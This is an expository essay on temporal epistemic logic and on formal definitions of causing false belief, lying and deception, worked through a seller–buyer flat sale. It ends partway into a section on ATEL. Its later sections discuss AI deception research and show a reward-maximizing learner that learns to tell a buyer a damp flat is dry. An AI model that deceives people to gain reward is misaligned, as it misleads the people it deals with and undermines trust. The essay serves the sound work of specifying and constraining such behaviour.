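# Specifying what an agent must not cause others to believe in temporal epistemic logic

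## Knowledge, belief and time as formal logic

Temporal epistemic logic is a family of formal languages for describing what someone knows or believes and how that changes over time. It grew out of epistemic logic, which deals with knowledge and belief, and temporal logic, which deals with words such as "next", "until" and "always". The foundational text of epistemic logic is Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, credit Sato with the first formal propositional logic of knowledge and time together, in 1977. Computer scientists have since used such logics to analyse distributed systems and security protocols.

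Some rules for an AI agent concern what another party knows or believes. For example, the agent must not reveal a secret or leave a person with a false belief. Here "the agent" always means the party bound by the rule, and "the observer" means the party whose knowledge or belief the rule concerns.

This section uses one example throughout. A seller (the agent) has a flat on the market and knows whether it is damp (d) and whether the reserve price, the least the seller would take, is low (r). A buyer (the observer, h) knows neither. The seller gets one turn to speak, and can say "damp", say "no damp" or stay silent. The seller can lie, and the buyer believes whatever the seller says. The seller must follow two rules. The buyer must not find out whether the reserve price is low, and must not believe the flat is dry when it is damp.

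### What the buyer knows

Two facts that can each be true or false give four possible worlds. In w1 the flat is damp and the reserve low; in w2 it is damp and the reserve is not low; in w3 it is dry and the reserve low; in w4 it is dry and the reserve is not low. Epistemic logic represents the buyer's ignorance by a relation on these worlds, the indistinguishability relation ∼_h, which links two worlds when nothing the buyer has seen tells them apart. At the start it links all four to one another. The seller's own relation links each world only to itself. The truth clause for knowledge is then:

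K_h φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ with w ∼_h w′.

Suppose w1 is the actual world. K_h d is false there because the buyer cannot rule out w3, where the flat is dry. K_h ¬d is also false because the flat is damp in w1 itself. A surveyor then holds a reliable damp meter to the wall in front of the buyer. The reading removes the links between the damp worlds and the dry ones, which leaves w1 linked only to itself and w2. The flat is damp in both, so K_h d becomes true at w1. The buyer still doesn't know whether the reserve is low, because it is low in w1 but not in w2. Operators can also nest. If K_s stands for the seller's knowledge, K_h (K_s d ∨ K_s ¬d) is true from the beginning. In all four worlds the seller knows whether the flat is damp, so the buyer knows that the seller knows.

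Every world is indistinguishable from itself, so the buyer can know φ (K_h φ) at a world only if φ is true there. The obvious way to write "the flat is damp and the buyer thinks it is dry", d ∧ K_h ¬d, is therefore false in every world of every model, and a rule against it forbids nothing. The nearest K formula is d ∧ ¬K_h d, which means that the flat is damp and the buyer does not know it. It covers both a buyer with an open mind and a buyer with a false belief. A rule against it would require the seller to disclose the damp and, since sellers can lie, to prove it.

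The clause also treats the buyer as a perfect reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what they know. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill observe that the interesting question in security is what an observer with limited computing power can work out, and they suggest replacing K with a computational notion of knowledge. Assuming a perfect reasoner is conservative for secrecy, because a limited reasoner cannot deduce anything that a perfect one cannot. The assumption is not conservative for false belief, since real people also come to believe false things through bad inferences that a perfect reasoner would never make.

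### What the buyer believes

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, define belief in terms of knowledge and plausibility. Their model takes the worlds that the observer cannot rule out and ranks them by how plausible the observer finds them. The observer believes φ, written B_h φ, when the observer knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. With finitely many worlds and one ranking that the observer is sure of, this means that φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. A belief can be false because the actual world need not be one of these.

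The seller could have said "no damp" in any of the four worlds, so the message rules none of them out, and K_h ¬d stays false even where the flat is dry. But the buyer takes statements as true, which in this framework means ranking worlds where the statement is true above worlds where it is a lie. The top-ranked worlds are w3 and w4, both dry, so B_h ¬d is true at all four worlds. The flat is damp at w1 and w2, so d ∧ B_h ¬d is true there, and this formula expresses the false belief that K could not.

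A simpler model of trust, which deletes the worlds in which the statement is false, works only for truthful announcements. After a lie, it would delete the actual world, and the buyer would "know" something untrue.

Belief is defined by a ranking because, if it meant a probability above one half, an observer could believe two claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose the buyer gives 60% to "not damp" and, independently, 60% to "reserve not low". The buyer then gives only 36% to both together, and so would believe each claim but not their conjunction. Friedman and Halpern therefore use only plausibility measures on which an observer who believes two claims also believes their conjunction. They add two mild conditions: the observer ranks only worlds that the observer cannot rule out, and does not find everything utterly implausible. Beliefs are then consistent, and observers know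 what they believe and believe whatever they know. Unlike knowledge, belief can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hintikka, among others, treats this as the defining difference between the two.

The buyer example depends on the assumption that the buyer trusts the seller. Friedman and Halpern describe an island with two tribes, one that usually tells the truth and one that usually lies. A visitor, Alice, does not know which tribe her informant Bob belongs to. His statement is plausible if he belongs to one tribe and implausible if he belongs to the other. Alice considers both possible, so she ends up believing neither the statement nor its negation. A buyer as wary as Alice would not acquire a false belief from "no damp", so the seller's lie would break no rule about belief. A rule against false belief therefore always depends on a model of how the observer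 responds to evidence, which someone has to supply.

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) uses temporal epistemic logic to specify how networked devices should regain an accurate picture of their surroundings after a disturbance, and it uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. This does little harm as loose vocabulary, but in the seller's case the choice between a knowledge operator and a belief operator determines whether the rule forbids anything.

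### Adding time

A run is one complete history of the system, an infinite sequence of states that starts at time 0. In the flat sale, nobody has spoken at time 0, the seller takes their one turn at time 1, and nothing changes after that. With four worlds and three messages, there are twelve runs.

Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) give a compact definition of LTLK, linear temporal logic with knowledge. Its formulas start from basic facts such as d and r and combine them with ¬ (not), ∨ (or), X (next), U (until) and a K for each party. Truth is relative to a run π and a moment i:

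- A basic fact is true at (π, i) if it holds in the state that π has reached at moment i. The symbols ¬ and ∨ work as usual.
- X φ is true at (π, i) if φ is true at (π, i+1).
- φ U ψ is true at (π, i) if ψ is true at some moment i′ ≥ i of π, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including i′.
- K_h φ is true at (π, i) if φ is true at (π′, i) for every run π′ that the observer cannot distinguish from π up to moment i.

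The two abbreviations used most in practice are F φ ("eventually φ"), short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ"), short for ¬F ¬φ. G φ covers the present moment as well as the future.

The clause for K compares runs only up to the present. Two runs that look alike to the buyer at time 0 may differ at time 1, so the buyer cannot know at time 0 which message is coming. LTLK has no belief operator B, but Friedman and Halpern's framework defines one in the same style. It ranks the runs that the K clause quantifies over by plausibility, and B_h φ is true when φ is true at moment i on all the most plausible runs.

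The meaning of "cannot distinguish up to moment i" depends on what the observer remembers. Maubert and colleagues treat two histories as indistinguishable when they have the same length and look the same to the observer at every position. This definition assumes perfect recall, meaning the observer remembers everything observed so far, and synchrony, meaning the observer knows how many steps have passed. Suppose the surveyor shows the buyer the damp reading and then moves on to the kitchen. A buyer with perfect recall can still rule out the two dry worlds, but a buyer who goes only by the latest observation must again consider all four worlds possible.

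Halpern and O'Neill argue that one should prove secrecy assuming that observers have perfect recall, rather than rely on them to forget. This is sound advice for secrets, but perfect recall is not a cautious assumption when the concern is false belief. A buyer who forgets a warning about damp may again believe the flat is dry, and a model with perfect recall would miss this.

Perfect recall also makes it harder to decide whether a formula of knowledge and time is true in every system. According to a summary by Halpern and colleagues, the problem needs polynomial space when nothing is assumed about memory. With perfect recall, it needs doubly exponential time for one agent, and for two or more agents the time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

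### The secrecy rule, checked by hand

The seller's first rule becomes

G ¬(K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r),

at no time does the buyer know whether the reserve is low. It is the mirror image of an example from Maubert and colleagues, in which patrolling drones must always know, for every zone, whether it is safe. Both halves matter. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, uses a one-sided version, in which a father plans to bring home a birthday present without his daughter coming to know that he has it. The one-sided formula ¬K_h r would let the buyer learn that the reserve is *not* low, which is also information about the price.

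At time 0 the buyer cannot tell the twelve runs apart, and the reserve is low on six of them, so the buyer knows neither r nor ¬r. After "damp", four runs remain, one for each world. The reserve is low on only two of these, so the rule still holds. The same is true after "no damp" and after silence, so secrecy holds on all twelve runs.

This verdict depends on which runs the system contains. Suppose the seller stays silent whenever the reserve is low and otherwise tells the truth about the damp, and the buyer knows this. Then only four runs are possible: silence in w1 and w3, "damp" in w2, and "no damp" in w4. After silence, the buyer considers only w1 and w3 possible, so K_h r is true. After "damp", the buyer considers only w2 possible, so K_h ¬r is true. Secrecy fails on every run, although the seller never mentions the price.

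What the buyer learns also depends on whether the buyer can keep track of time. A buyer who cannot count steps cannot tell deliberate silence from the moment before the seller's turn, when a high reserve was still possible. That buyer learns nothing from silence, but still learns something from "damp" or "no damp".

The secrecy rule is weaker than it looks because K requires certainty. Halpern and O'Neill imagine that Bob types a random word and Alice's screen shows it, except that with a small probability a cosmic ray replaces it with another random word. Alice can never rule out any word, so Bob's secret is safe by the K standard. But with 1,000 words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, seeing a word on her screen raises her probability that Bob typed it from 0.1% to about 99%. A seller who stays silent when the reserve is low, with rare exceptions, would pass the rule in the same way.

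Halpern and O'Neill's remedy requires the observer's probabilities for the secret to be the same whatever the observer sees. A cruder remedy replaces K with B. The buyer believes whatever the buyer knows, so G ¬(B_h r ∨ B_h ¬r) forbids everything the K version forbids, and also forbids confident guesses.

### The false-belief rule, checked by hand

The second rule is

G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d),

at no time is the flat damp while the buyer believes it dry. Assume first that the buyer starts with no leaning either way, and that the seller could send any message in any world. The reserve price makes no difference, so six cases cover the twelve runs.

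| Message | Flat | Buyer's belief about damp | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "damp" | damp | damp | holds |
| "damp" | dry | damp (false) | holds |
| "no damp" | damp | dry (false) | fails |
| "no damp" | dry | dry | holds |
| silence | damp | none | holds |
| silence | dry | none | holds |

The rule excludes the false belief that a seller would want to create, that a damp flat is dry. It allows the false belief in the second row, where the buyer thinks a dry flat is damp. To exclude both errors, a designer has to add ¬(¬d ∧ B_h d) inside the G.

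Silence satisfies the rule only because the buyer had no prior leaning. Most buyers probably assume that a flat is dry unless they hear otherwise. If the buyer's ranking reflects that assumption, B_h ¬d is true at time 0. The rule then fails on every run with a damp flat before the seller speaks, and even an honest "damp" cannot repair it, because G covers the present.

The formula X G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) applies only from the step after the message. In a damp flat, saying "damp" now satisfies the rule, while silence breaks it by leaving the buyer mistaken, so the formula imposes a duty to disclose. It does not settle whether a silent seller has *caused* the buyer's mistake, because it does not represent where the belief came from.

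### The learner's side

The logic describes runs and minds. Machine learning has its own vocabulary for agents, and four terms from it are enough here.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of the environment in which a learner acts. It has a set of states and actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For the seller, a state records whether the flat is damp, whether the reserve is low and what the seller has said so far. The actions are the three messages. A run, in the logician's sense, is a sequence of states that the process can produce.

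A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Bolander defines it as a mapping from states to actions in which the agent must choose the same action in situations it cannot tell apart. "Always say 'no damp'" and "stay silent when the reserve is low, otherwise tell the truth" are both policies. Learning algorithms often use policies that pick actions at random with set probabilities. The policy determines which runs can occur, so if the observer knows the policy, it also determines what K_h ranges over.

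A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the learner searches for a policy with the highest expected total, usually discounting later rewards by a fixed factor per step. Suppose the reward is the sale price, and the buyer pays 200,000 if they believe the flat is dry, 190,000 if they have no belief either way and 180,000 if they believe it is damp. The best policy is then to say "no damp" in all four worlds, which breaks the false-belief rule in two of them.

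In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the learner does not see the full state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and it acts on the history of those observations or on a probability distribution over states that it computes from them. This distribution is usually called a "belief state", but it describes the learner's uncertainty, whereas B_h describes the observer's. The seller sees d and r, but whether this particular buyer assumes that flats are dry is a hidden part of the seller's state.

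The two rules are exact, but in their present form they provide neither the number that training requires at each step nor the verdict that a safeguard requires on each action before the agent takes it. Whether the rules hold at a given moment depends on runs that never took place and on what another party finds plausible. Can such a formula be converted into a signal that a learner can train on, or into a constraint that a designer can enforce on the learner?

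## What counts as causing someone to believe something

The false-belief rule G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) fails whenever the buyer wrongly thinks the flat is dry, even if the seller was abroad. A rule for the seller should presumably depend on what the seller did. The designer must decide which beliefs the buyer needs protection from, and how the seller's conduct must be connected to a belief to count as causing it.

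### Which beliefs to forbid

In the formulas below, the damp and the reserve price stay the same from one step to the next. Learning a secret means going from not knowing whether the reserve is low to knowing it:

¬(K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r) ∧ X (K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r).

Acquiring a false belief has the same shape, with belief in place of knowledge:

d ∧ ¬B_h ¬d ∧ X B_h ¬d.

Keeping a false belief that the seller could have corrected takes more than LTLK offers:

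d ∧ B_h ¬d ∧ X B_h ¬d ∧ ◇[s] X ¬B_h ¬d.

Here [s]φ means that the seller's choice ensures φ, and ◇ means "on some run that passes through the present moment". The last part of the formula therefore requires that the seller could have made a choice that would have ended the belief. K_h cannot express this because it ranges over the runs that look the same to the buyer, rather than the runs that pass through the present moment.

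The buyer can also be wrong about the seller's own beliefs:

B_h B_s ¬d ∧ ¬B_s ¬d.

Suppose the seller says "no damp", but the buyer has brought a damp meter, sees from it that there is damp, and thinks the seller has made an honest mistake. The original rule holds, because the buyer has no false belief about the flat. But the buyer does have a false belief about the seller, which will make the buyer too trusting when they discuss the boiler. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, discusses a definition of lying by B. O'Neill (not Halpern's co-author) that uses this kind of belief: the liar intends the listener to think that the liar believes the statement. Heidenreich counts this against the definition, because a liar normally wants the listener to believe the statement itself.

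The same review lists eight forms of deception that Sakama and Caminada based on work by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan. By speaking or keeping silent, a deceiver can make someone start believing a falsehood, keep believing it, stop believing the truth, or continue not to believe the truth. A seller who talks the buyer out of believing an accurate damp reading, but leaves them with no opinion, has made them lose a true belief without breaking a rule against B_h ¬d. To prevent this, a designer would also have to forbid d ∧ B_h d ∧ X ¬B_h d.

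### Four cases

Four cases are enough to distinguish the main readings of "cause". In all of them the flat is damp, the seller knows it, and the buyer ends up believing it is dry.

- The lie: the buyer has no prior leaning, and the seller says "no damp".
- The misleading truth: the buyer has no prior leaning. The seller says, truthfully, "I repainted the walls last month", and the buyer concludes that they must be dry.
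- Silence: the buyer assumes that flats are dry, and the seller says nothing.
- The survey: the buyer has no prior leaning and the seller says nothing. In the same step a surveyor, with whom the seller has had no dealings, wrongly reports that the flat is dry.

The buyer believes what the seller says about damp but trusts a survey over the seller. A survey takes place only in the survey case, although one was possible in the others. The buyer's prices are the same as before.

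### The outcome, and what would have happened otherwise

Under the outcome reading, the seller breaks the rule whenever the buyer holds the false belief, whoever produced it. The formula X G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) applies this rule from the step after the seller's turn, and it fails in all four cases. This reading protects the buyer most fully and needs no counterfactuals. But in the survey case, nothing the seller could have said would have helped, so no policy would have satisfied the rule. The rule also gives a learning agent a reason to keep the buyer away from surveyors, since any survey might be wrong and the seller would be held responsible.

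On the but-for reading, the seller causes a belief if it would not have arisen had the seller acted otherwise. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give the standard formal version. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. The event X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both are true and φ becomes false when one sets X to some other value and recomputes the other variables from their equations. In the flat sale, X is the seller's message. Changing it to "damp" removes the false belief in the cases of the lie, the remark about the paint and silence. It makes no difference in the survey case, so the seller is not a cause there.

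An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. In Kerkhove and colleagues' example of a semi-autonomous car, the obstacle detector and the driving assistant are both but-for causes of the car avoiding a collision. The but-for test can also miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the seller can only lie or stay silent, and if the seller had stayed silent, a careless surveyor would have reported that the flat was dry. The seller lies, so the surveyor never reports. The buyer would have held the same false belief without the lie, so the lie fails the but-for test.

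The modified Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause fixes this by letting the assessor hold some other variables at their actual values while changing X. If the surveyor stays absent, as actually happened, removing the lie removes the belief, so the lie is a cause. Kerkhove and colleagues also translate a causal model into a game and prove that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy in that game that prevents the outcome, provided everyone else acts as the model prescribes.

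### Active and passive responsibility

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines responsibility in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite runs. An agent strategy and an environment strategy together produce one run, and an environment specification limits the possible environment strategies. The agent bears passive responsibility for an outcome ω if ω happened and some other agent strategy would have avoided it against the same environment strategy. It bears active responsibility if its strategy produces ω against every environment strategy the specification allows, and ω was not inevitable.

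In one example, a robot looks after a plant, which rain may also water. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, the robot is passively responsible for the plant's death. If the robot waters the plant morning and evening, it is actively responsible for the plant getting water at least once, whether or not it rains.

LTLf has no belief operator, so to apply these definitions to the flat sale, a designer has to treat "the buyer believes the flat is dry" as an ordinary proposition that the environment controls, and write the buyer's reactions into the specification. The outcome ω is then that the run ends with the flat damp and this proposition true.

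Passive responsibility is the but-for test again and gives the same verdicts. Active responsibility means that the agent's strategy was enough to guarantee the outcome. The seller is not actively responsible in any of the four cases, even after an outright lie, because a surveyor could have turned up with a correct report. If the specification rules out surveys, the liar becomes actively responsible, but so does a silent seller whose buyer is certain to go on assuming that flats are dry.

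The definition of passive responsibility assumes that the assessor knows what the environment would have done had the agent chosen differently. A transcript of the sale does not show that. When the assessor has only such a record, De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if at least one environment strategy consistent with the record would make the agent responsible. By this test, the seller in the survey case is responsible, because the record is consistent with a surveyor who would have stayed away had the seller said "damp".

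They recommend a narrower notion, inexcusable passive responsibility. The agent has no excuse if another strategy would have avoided ω and does at least as well as the chosen one at avoiding ω against every possible environment strategy. An agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility by playing a best-effort strategy, one that no other strategy strictly dominates, because such strategies always exist. This makes the notion attractive as a constraint on a learner.

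However, it can excuse a seller who lies in the flat sale. The specification may allow a surveyor whose finding about the damp is wrong when the seller honestly says "damp" and correct when the seller lies. With that surveyor, lying leaves the buyer with more accurate beliefs than honesty does, so honesty does not dominate lying and the liar is excused. A formula that describes one run at a time cannot require the surveyor's finding to be the same whatever the seller says.

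Checking a given strategy for anticipated passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the size of the outcome formula, and checking it for the inexcusable kind is 2EXPTIME-complete. Both checks take doubly exponential time in the size of the environment specification but polynomial time in the size of the strategy.

### Seeing to it that someone believes

STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", treats time as a tree. Many histories pass through each moment, and an agent's choice narrows them down without usually settling on one. As Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, set it out, [i stit]φ is true when φ holds on every history that i's choice leaves open. By this standard everybody sees to it that the sun rises. The deliberative operator excludes such cases by requiring that φ could have failed:

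[i dstit]φ = [i stit]φ ∧ ¬□φ,

where □ means "on every history through this moment". De Giacomo and colleagues treat active responsibility as the counterpart of this operator, and passive responsibility as the counterpart of another STIT notion, "could have been prevented". The formula [s dstit] X (d ∧ B_h ¬d) accordingly fails in all four cases for as long as a correct survey remains possible.

A further difficulty arises when the rule protects what the buyer does, such as paying 200,000. The natural formula, [s stit] X [h dstit] pay, can never be true. If the seller's choice ensured that the buyer would deliberately pay, then paying would be inevitable by the next moment, and nobody deliberately sees to the inevitable. Lorini and Sartor get round this by adding a set of rational choices for each agent, meaning the choices that fit the agent's preferences:

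[i infl j]φ = [i stit] X [j rdstit]φ.

The operator [j rdstit]φ means that *if* j's choice is rational, j deliberately sees to it that φ. In one example, two people take turns choosing from an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. The second likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. By eating the apple, the first influences the second to eat the banana, although the pear remains available. A stronger operator, "sinfl", adds that φ would not have been the rational result of every choice open to the influencing agent i.

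Influence of this kind works on the other person's options. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, extend it to their beliefs. Their belief operator resembles Friedman and Halpern's, except that it sorts histories into plausible and implausible instead of ranking them. They then define

Persuades(i, j, φ) = K_i^post [i dstit] X B_j φ

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X ¬φ.

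K_i^post represents what agent i knows given i's choice of action. An agent thus persuades someone of φ when it knowingly sees to it that they come to believe φ or continue to believe it, and deceives them when it does so while thinking φ is false. Further clauses distinguish malevolent deception, where the deceiver thinks the belief will be bad for the victim, from benevolent and reckless deception.

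Bonnet and colleagues write that they capture deception by telling the truth only as persuasion. That is correct if φ is the sentence spoken, since the seller did repaint the walls. But if φ is ¬d, the conclusion the buyer draws, their formula counts the remark about the paint as deception, provided the seller knows that the buyer is certain to draw that conclusion. This is a strong requirement. In their worked example, a bot persuades a man with back pain that a drug is not addictive, and it counts as a deceiver because the premises include that it knows its suggestion will work. A seller who lies to a buyer who might commission a survey doesn't know that the lie will work, so the formula doesn't count the lie as deception.

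### Side effects, knowledge and intention

Deliberative STIT also treats every avoidable consequence of a choice as deliberate. Leturc and Bonnet (2020) object to this in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, using the example of a driver who crashes a car to collect the insurance and kills someone. The driver crashed the car deliberately but did not kill anyone deliberately, yet deliberative STIT counts both as deliberate. Their BIAT ("bringing it about that") logic therefore uses two operators. E_i φ means that i's actions lead to φ, side effects included, and E_i^d φ means that φ is a deliberate effect of i's actions. Agents know their deliberate effects, and a consequence of a deliberate effect need not be deliberate.

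In the main definitions below, q stands for "the buyer buys". Each definition also allows for other things the seller deliberately brings about at the same time.

- Persuasion: E_s^d B_h φ. The seller deliberately makes the buyer believe φ.
- Manipulation: E_s^d (E_h q ∧ ¬K_h E_s^d E_h q). The seller deliberately gets the buyer to buy and keeps the buyer from knowing that this was deliberate.
- Coercion: E_s^d (E_h^d q ∧ K_h E_s^d E_h^d q). The seller gets the buyer to buy deliberately and makes sure that the buyer knows about the pressure.
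- Credible lie: B_s ¬φ ∧ E_s^d (B_h φ ∧ ¬K_h B_s ¬φ). The seller disbelieves φ, makes the buyer believe it, and hides the disbelief.

Leturc and Bonnet also prove that if i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, then i's own actions lead to φ. A seller who bribes the surveyor is therefore responsible for the report, which seems right. The weakness is that the definition takes the deliberate effects as given. In their example of an online seller who builds up a customer's trust to make a sale, the model lists, for each possible world, the effects the seller intends. Anyone applying the definition to a trained agent would first have to find that list.

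Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, distinguishes three levels of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for a state of affairs if it brought it about, informationally responsible if it also did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it also did so on purpose. Each level has an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions. An estate agent who tells a buyer in good faith that a house has no damp, and is wrong, is only causally responsible for the buyer's false belief. Ramírez Abarca's logic has an operator for each component of responsibility. These include obligation, because blame for an omission depends on what the agent ought to have done.

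### Reading belief and intention off behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that needs no access to anyone's mental states, only to how their behaviour would change. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and build a shield around it. The setting is a structural causal game, a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and some are their payoffs. Its definitions are:

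- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the agent would be content with the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ and φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

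Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. The target sees the move and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding attack and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The target holds off, as it would if it had seen strength, and would attack if it had seen weakness, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. Defending earns the weak signaller 2, while retreating would bring an attack and earn 1. If the target were certain not to attack, retreating would earn 3 and the signaller would retreat, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The signaller does not believe itself strong, since it defends whatever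 its type.

In the flat sale, the buyer decides what price to pay. A buyer who pays 200,000 acts as if they had seen a dry flat, and would have paid 180,000 had they seen the damp, so they believe it is dry. The liar would say "damp" just as happily if the 200,000 were guaranteed, so the liar intends the price and deceives the buyer. The same reasoning covers the remark about the paint, and also silence if the seller keeps quiet to get the price. A seller who keeps quiet only because they find talking to buyers tiresome would do so even if the price were guaranteed, so they deceive nobody. In the survey case, no message would have changed the price, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, point out that under this definition an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence.

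These definitions do not require the agent to guarantee its effect, so they cover the lie that active responsibility misses, but they have two drawbacks. First, whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternative policy is used for comparison. Silence earns the seller no more than lying would, so the motive for silence shows only when it is compared with honesty. Second, a belief exists under these definitions only if it affects a decision in the model. If the price were fixed, a buyer could be sure the flat was dry, in the sense of B_h, and still have no belief about it in this sense.

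The intention test also misses false beliefs that an agent causes as by-products. Suppose a learner's reward depends only on ending conversations quickly, and "no damp" is the shortest reply that ends one. The learner would give that reply whatever price the buyer paid, so it does not intend to cause the buyer's decision.

### Must deception be intended, and can silence deceive?

Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional and whether the deceiver must disbelieve the claim. In the majority view that Heidenreich extracts from their work, deception requires that there is a victim, that the deceiver disbelieves the claim, intends to deceive and supplies evidence, and that the victim falls for it. Jonathan Adler is among those who hold that deception need not be intentional. Chisholm and Feehan require only that the speaker not believe the claim, so their condition also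 covers people who neither know nor care whether it is true.

The evidence condition is the main reason the survey case does not count as deception. Heidenreich imagines an estate agent who dresses like an expert, and a customer who takes him for one only because a friend said so. The outfit could have misled the customer but did not, so the agent has not deceived anyone. Definitions without this condition can wrongly count cases as deception. One by B. O'Neill requires only that i intends j to believe p, that i believes p is false, and that j believes p. A seller who hopes the buyer will be mistaken meets all three requirements when an incompetent surveyor misleads the buyer. None of the modal logic definitions of deception that Heidenreich reviews satisfies every condition.

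Under the evidence condition, silence is not deception, because a silent seller supplies no evidence. Thomas Carson calls it withholding information, which means intentionally failing to offer information that would have corrected or prevented a false belief. Some philosophers call even that a lie. Four of the eight forms of deception that Sakama and Caminada list are omissions, and Starace and colleagues also count strategic omission as deception.

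Writers on AI disagree about whether deception requires intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intentions aside and considers whether a system's signals produce false beliefs that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intent out, because it is unsettled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. By contrast, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires that the deceiver privately keep an accurate representation of the truth while misleading someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead, but it allows beliefs to be attributed based on how a system functions.

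This disagreement is partly about the definition's purpose. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes whether a system produces deceptive outcomes from whether deception explains why the model chose its behaviour. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training made the false continuation likely. Someone investigating whether a model schemes needs to distinguish that case from scheming. But a person who comes to believe the misconception has the same false belief either way, so a constraint meant to protect the observer should cover both cases.

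### The verdicts

| Reading of "cause" | Lie | Misleading truth | Silence | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| But-for, passive responsibility | violation | violation | violation | none |
| Active responsibility, deliberative STIT | none | none | none | none |
| Intention, in causal games | violation | violation | violation if for the price | none |
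| Intention and evidence | violation | violation | none | none |

The outcome reading forbids too much, because it holds the seller responsible for what the surveyor does. Active responsibility forbids too little, because it lets an agent lie whenever someone could have exposed the lie. Requiring intention also forbids too little for a learning agent, which can cause beliefs as unintended by-products of what it learns to do. Adding the evidence condition lets an agent stay silent whenever silence benefits it.

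The but-for reading comes closest, but under it a seller who says "no damp" in good faith breaks the rule. Adding a knowledge condition would fix that. The seller would then break the rule if the buyer ends up with the false belief, some other message would have avoided it, and the seller knew both that the flat was damp and that the buyer would be left believing otherwise. This is roughly the passive form of Ramírez Abarca's informational responsibility. It allows honest mistakes but still covers false beliefs that arise as a by-product, at least where the learner has seen the damp and can predict what the buyer will believe. The knowledge condition uses K_s, which depends on what the seller has observed, not on what the seller wants. The rule does impose a duty to speak up, so a designer would have to limit it to a list of facts that matter, or the seller would have to correct the buyer's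 false beliefs about everything else too.

"Some other message would have avoided it" is a claim about what the seller was able to do, and LTLK has no operator for ability.

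## Alternating-time temporal epistemic logic: what an agent can bring others to know

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, has an operator for what a group of agents can ensure whatever everyone else does. In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) added knowledge operators and called the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). In ATEL a designer can write that the seller is able to bring the buyer to know something, and can therefore also require that the seller lack that ability.

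### Games with limited observation

ATEL formulas describe games. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, use a model called a concurrent game structure, in which all agents choose their actions at the same time. With indistinguishability relations added, it has four parts:

- a set of agents, and a set of states with a list of the basic facts true in each;
- for each agent and state, the actions open to that agent there;
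- a transition function, which gives the next state once every agent has chosen an action;
- for each agent a, a relation ∼_a that links the states a cannot tell apart.

The flat sale needs sixteen states. Four are the starting worlds w1 to w4. In each, the seller picks one of three messages while the buyer can only listen. The next state records the world and the message, which adds twelve states. The buyer's relation ∼_h links the four starting states to one another, and links two later states when they record the same message.

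A strategy is a plan that gives an agent an action for every history of states that might arise. Suppose every agent in a group A has fixed a strategy, and write F_A for the collection. The outcome set out(q, F_A) contains every infinite path from state q that can still occur when the agents outside A act as they please. The truth clause for ability is then:

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at q if and only if there is a collection of strategies F_A such that φ is true at the next state on every path in out(q, F_A).

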